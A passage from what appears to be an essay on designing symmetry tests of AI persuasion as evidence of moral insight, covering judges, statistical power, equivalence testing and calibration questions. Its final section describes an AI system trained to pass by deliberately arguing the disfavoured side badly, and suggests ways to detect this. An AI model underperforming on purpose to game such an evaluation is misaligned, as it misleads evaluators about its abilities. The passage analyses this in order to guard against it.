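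The team could also measure what people do. In *Philosophical arguments can boost charitable giving*, people who read one of five promising arguments for donating gave away about $1 more of a possible $10 bonus than people who read an unrelated text. Asking people to donate money makes it costly to give an answer only because it sounds respectable. But it also biases the test against arguments for donating, because people persuaded that they ought to donate must give up money to act on their view, while people persuaded of the opposite can keep it.

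### Judges who resemble the advocate

Because an AI judge may share the advocate's opinions, Dementaviciute and colleagues used a listener and a judge that were not among the fifteen models they tested. Models from different developers still share a lot of training text, so this control is only partial.

Results may also depend on which simulated listener a team uses. One of the nine tests asked models to persuade two simulated people to eat less meat, and the models that did best with one tended, if anything, to do worse with the other. A team that used only one simulated listener could easily mistake that character's quirks for a quality of the arguments.

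Human judges are better for the main result, preferably from several countries and with different eating habits. AI judges are cheap enough to use for testing the instructions beforehand. The team should report results for each group separately as well as together, because opposite gaps in two groups can cancel out in the combined result.

### Why "no significant difference" doesn't establish symmetry

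Suppose the case against eating pork persuades 60 of 100 listeners, and the case for eating it persuades 50 of another 100. A standard significance test gives a p-value of about 0.16, so the team would report no significant difference. But the 95% confidence interval runs from a 4-point advantage for the case for eating pork to a 24-point advantage for the case against. With so few listeners, the team would miss a real gap between 60% and 50% about seven times in ten.

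The team needs about 390 people per side to have an 80% chance of detecting that gap at the usual 5% significance level, according to the standard formula in *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials*. If a test of that size found no significant difference, that would be some evidence against a gap of 10 points, but the test could easily have missed a gap of 5.

Showing that two success rates are nearly equal takes a different method, equivalence testing. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, explains that an experiment can't show that a difference is exactly zero, but can show that it is too small to matter. The team first chooses a margin, say 5 percentage points. It then runs two one-sided tests, one to rule out an advantage of 5 points or more for the case against pork and the other to rule out an equally large advantage for the case in favour. If both advantages are ruled out,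 the team can call the result symmetrical within 5 points. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −5 and 5 points.

When success rates are near 50%, a yes-or-no result has a standard deviation of 0.5, so a 5-point margin is 0.1 standard deviations. By Lakens's figures, a test at the 5% level then needs 1,713 people per side for an 80% chance of showing that the gap is within that margin. A 10-point margin would need only 429. Both numbers assume the true gap is zero. If it is 2 points, showing that it is below 5 takes about 3,400 people per side.

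The table applies the 5-point margin to some invented results.

| People per side | Success rates | 90% interval for the gap, in points | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60% and 50% | −1.5 to 21.5 | Undecided |
| 1,700 | 60% and 50% | 7.2 to 12.8 | Different |
| 1,700 | 51% and 50% | −1.8 to 3.8 | Symmetrical within the margin |
| 10,000 | 52% and 50% | 0.8 to 3.2 | Different, but still within the margin |

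A test needs fewer listeners if it measures how far people move on a scale than if it counts who changes sides. With 1,092 people, Costello and colleagues could rule out a difference of more than about 4 points out of 100 between promoting and debunking. Lyu and colleagues had 124 participants, so they could rule out only differences of roughly half a standard deviation or more.

Statistical methods can't determine the margin. In *Addressing Power of Equivalence Tests for Statistical Fairness Assessments*, which discusses whether medical AI works equally well for different groups of patients, Watson, Malik and colleagues (2026) argue that choosing the margin is an ethical and clinical decision. A team should choose it before seeing the data, since almost any result counts as symmetrical if the margin is wide enough.

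The test's designers should also choose the measure in advance. Watson and colleagues give an example in which an AI model detects a disease in 90% of patients in one group and 75% in another. The ratio of these detection rates is 0.83, which is within the margin they use. But the miss rates are 10% and 25%, a ratio of 2.5. In a symmetry test with the same success rates, being persuaded would be weak evidence and staying unpersuaded would be much stronger evidence, so a ratio based only on successes would hide most of the asymmetry.

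### Three comparisons that say more than one gap

A single gap has too many possible explanations, but the team can learn more by seeing what makes it grow or shrink. However, detecting a 10-point change in the gap takes about 785 people in each of four groups, or roughly 3,100 in all, which is four times as many as it takes to detect a single 10-point gap.

First, the team can vary the advocate's skill, for example by letting it choose the best of 16 drafts instead of sending its first. If one side has better arguments available, a stronger advocate should be more likely to find them, although the evidence from factual debates is mixed. Success rates near 100% would shrink the gap between the two sides regardless of the arguments' quality, so the questions must be hard enough to leave room for improvement.

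The test should also vary the judges' expertise. If the gap reflects better reasons, it should widen when judges know more. Researchers could take ordinary listeners and give a randomly chosen half of them a week with a balanced set of readings and some practice at finding flaws in arguments. This would be a better test than comparing philosophers with the general public, because people who already worry about animals may be more likely to study animal ethics. People on both sides should agree that the readings are balanced.

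The third comparison adds cross-examination. Some judges hear a single advocate, and others also hear an opponent question that advocate. If one case depends on a step that fails under questioning, the gap between the two cases should widen. The team should run this with both trained and untrained judges. In the mathematics training by Kenton and colleagues, a solver trained with a weakened judge and an extra rebuttal became nearly as accurate as one trained with the standard judge and no rebuttal.

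An opponent can also look more useful than it is. In one pairing that Elasky and colleagues tested, part of the critic's apparent benefit arose because the original instructions had made the judge do unusually badly without a critic. The team should therefore report the results with and without an opponent, as well as the difference.

Suppose the case against pork does better, and its lead grows in all three comparisons. You would expect this if it were the better case, but also if the readings, the questioning and the better drafts all made the pigs more vivid to people who already felt sorry for them.

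### What the results could mean

Each result has several possible explanations, and the last column of the table suggests ways to tell them apart.

| Result | Possible explanation | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetry | The question is balanced on its merits | The same judges favour the right side on questions with agreed answers, but this question stays even with better-informed judges and cross-examination |
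| Symmetry | Judges can't tell good reasons from bad ones | They also show no gap on questions with agreed answers |
| Symmetry | Better reasons on one side and a bias towards the other cancel out | A gap appears when judges learn more or answer in private |
| Symmetry | Different groups lean in opposite directions | Each group shows a clear gap when the team reports it separately |
| Asymmetry | One side has the better case | The gap grows in all three comparisons and appears with different advocates and groups of judges |
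| Asymmetry | Judges share a bias | The gap is already there when they see only the conclusion, and arguments add little to it |
| Asymmetry | The advocate argued one side badly | The gap disappears when another advocate takes over that side |
| Asymmetry | One answer is more respectable | The gap shrinks when judges answer in private |

People can easily overlook balanced questions because they tend to assume that a good judge would always find a winner. If two patients had equal claims to the last bed in a hospital, someone with perfect moral insight might find the arguments for each equally good. That person would lose points on a test that rewarded a large gap between the two sides. Even if one answer is right, the arguments anyone has thought of so far could be evenly matched.

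### Calibrating on questions with agreed answers

The team can interpret a symmetrical result on pork only if it knows that the same procedure can detect a better case when there is one. One way to check this is to include factual questions, as Kim and Flanigan did to find out whether models give way to social pressure only on moral matters. In a symmetry test, factual questions would show whether judges can recognise good evidence, but not whether they can recognise a good moral reason.

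Moral questions with near-universal agreement partly fill that gap. Suppose an advocate persuades 75% of listeners when arguing for the agreed answers and 45% when arguing for the opposite answers. These listeners can distinguish at least some good moral cases from bad ones. If the rates were 75% and 74%, you could infer almost nothing about the pork question from an even result on it.

The team needs cases that puzzle people at first but produce agreement once they have thought them through. Obvious cases don't work, because few people are undecided about whether it is wrong to torture a child for fun. A better example might be a complicated fee arrangement that slowly transfers an elderly client's savings to an adviser. Many listeners won't see at once whether it is fair, but nearly everyone who works through the figures will call it theft. The right side's advantage may then come mostly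 from the figures, however, rather than from moral insight.

Success on these questions may also not carry over to disputed ones. People may agree about the fee arrangement because they share an intuition about theft, and there may be no shared intuition about pigs to produce similar agreement. Choosing questions that people agree on also selects for easier ones, because if the wrong side had strong arguments, more people would probably believe it.

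Agreement can be mistaken, too. In 1850, a team in London could have found wide agreement that women shouldn't vote and used it to calibrate the test. The judges most easily persuaded that women shouldn't vote would then have scored best.

The team could look for a trend by using questions on which 95%, 85% and 75% of people agree. If the majority side's advantage shrinks as agreement falls, there is little reason to expect the test to work on a question that splits people evenly. If the advantage doesn't shrink, the case for relying on the test is somewhat better, although the team would be treating the majority as right even on questions where a quarter of people disagree.

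### Training an AI system to pass

A developer that wants to advertise that its AI system has moral insight might train it to score well on the test. Suppose the system persuades 70% of listeners when it argues for agreed moral answers and 65% when it argues against them. Arguing badly for the wrong side is an easier way to widen this gap than finding better arguments for the right side. If the system's success rate on the wrong side fell to 40%, the gap would grow from 5 points to 30. The system would be no better at defending the truth, and might have learned nothing about ethics except which answers the graders prefer.

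On disputed questions, it could do the same for whichever side it expects the graders to favour. The result would look like a discovery about pork but would reflect the developer's opinion. A developer could also make its system appear balanced by having it argue the stronger side a little worse.

The team should therefore look at the success rate on each side, not just the gap between them. If a similar system persuades 65% of listeners of the wrong answers and this one persuades only 40%, it is probably not arguing as well as it can. Having other systems argue the neglected side would show how strong that case can be. The team could also keep its questions secret, though a system that recognises the format may be able to game the test without having seen them.

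A more reliable remedy is to reward the advocate only for winning, whichever side it gets, and never for the gap. Arguing badly would then always lower its reward. But this would also train it to persuade people of conclusions that nearly everyone considers wrong, so the developer would need to keep that version away from the public.
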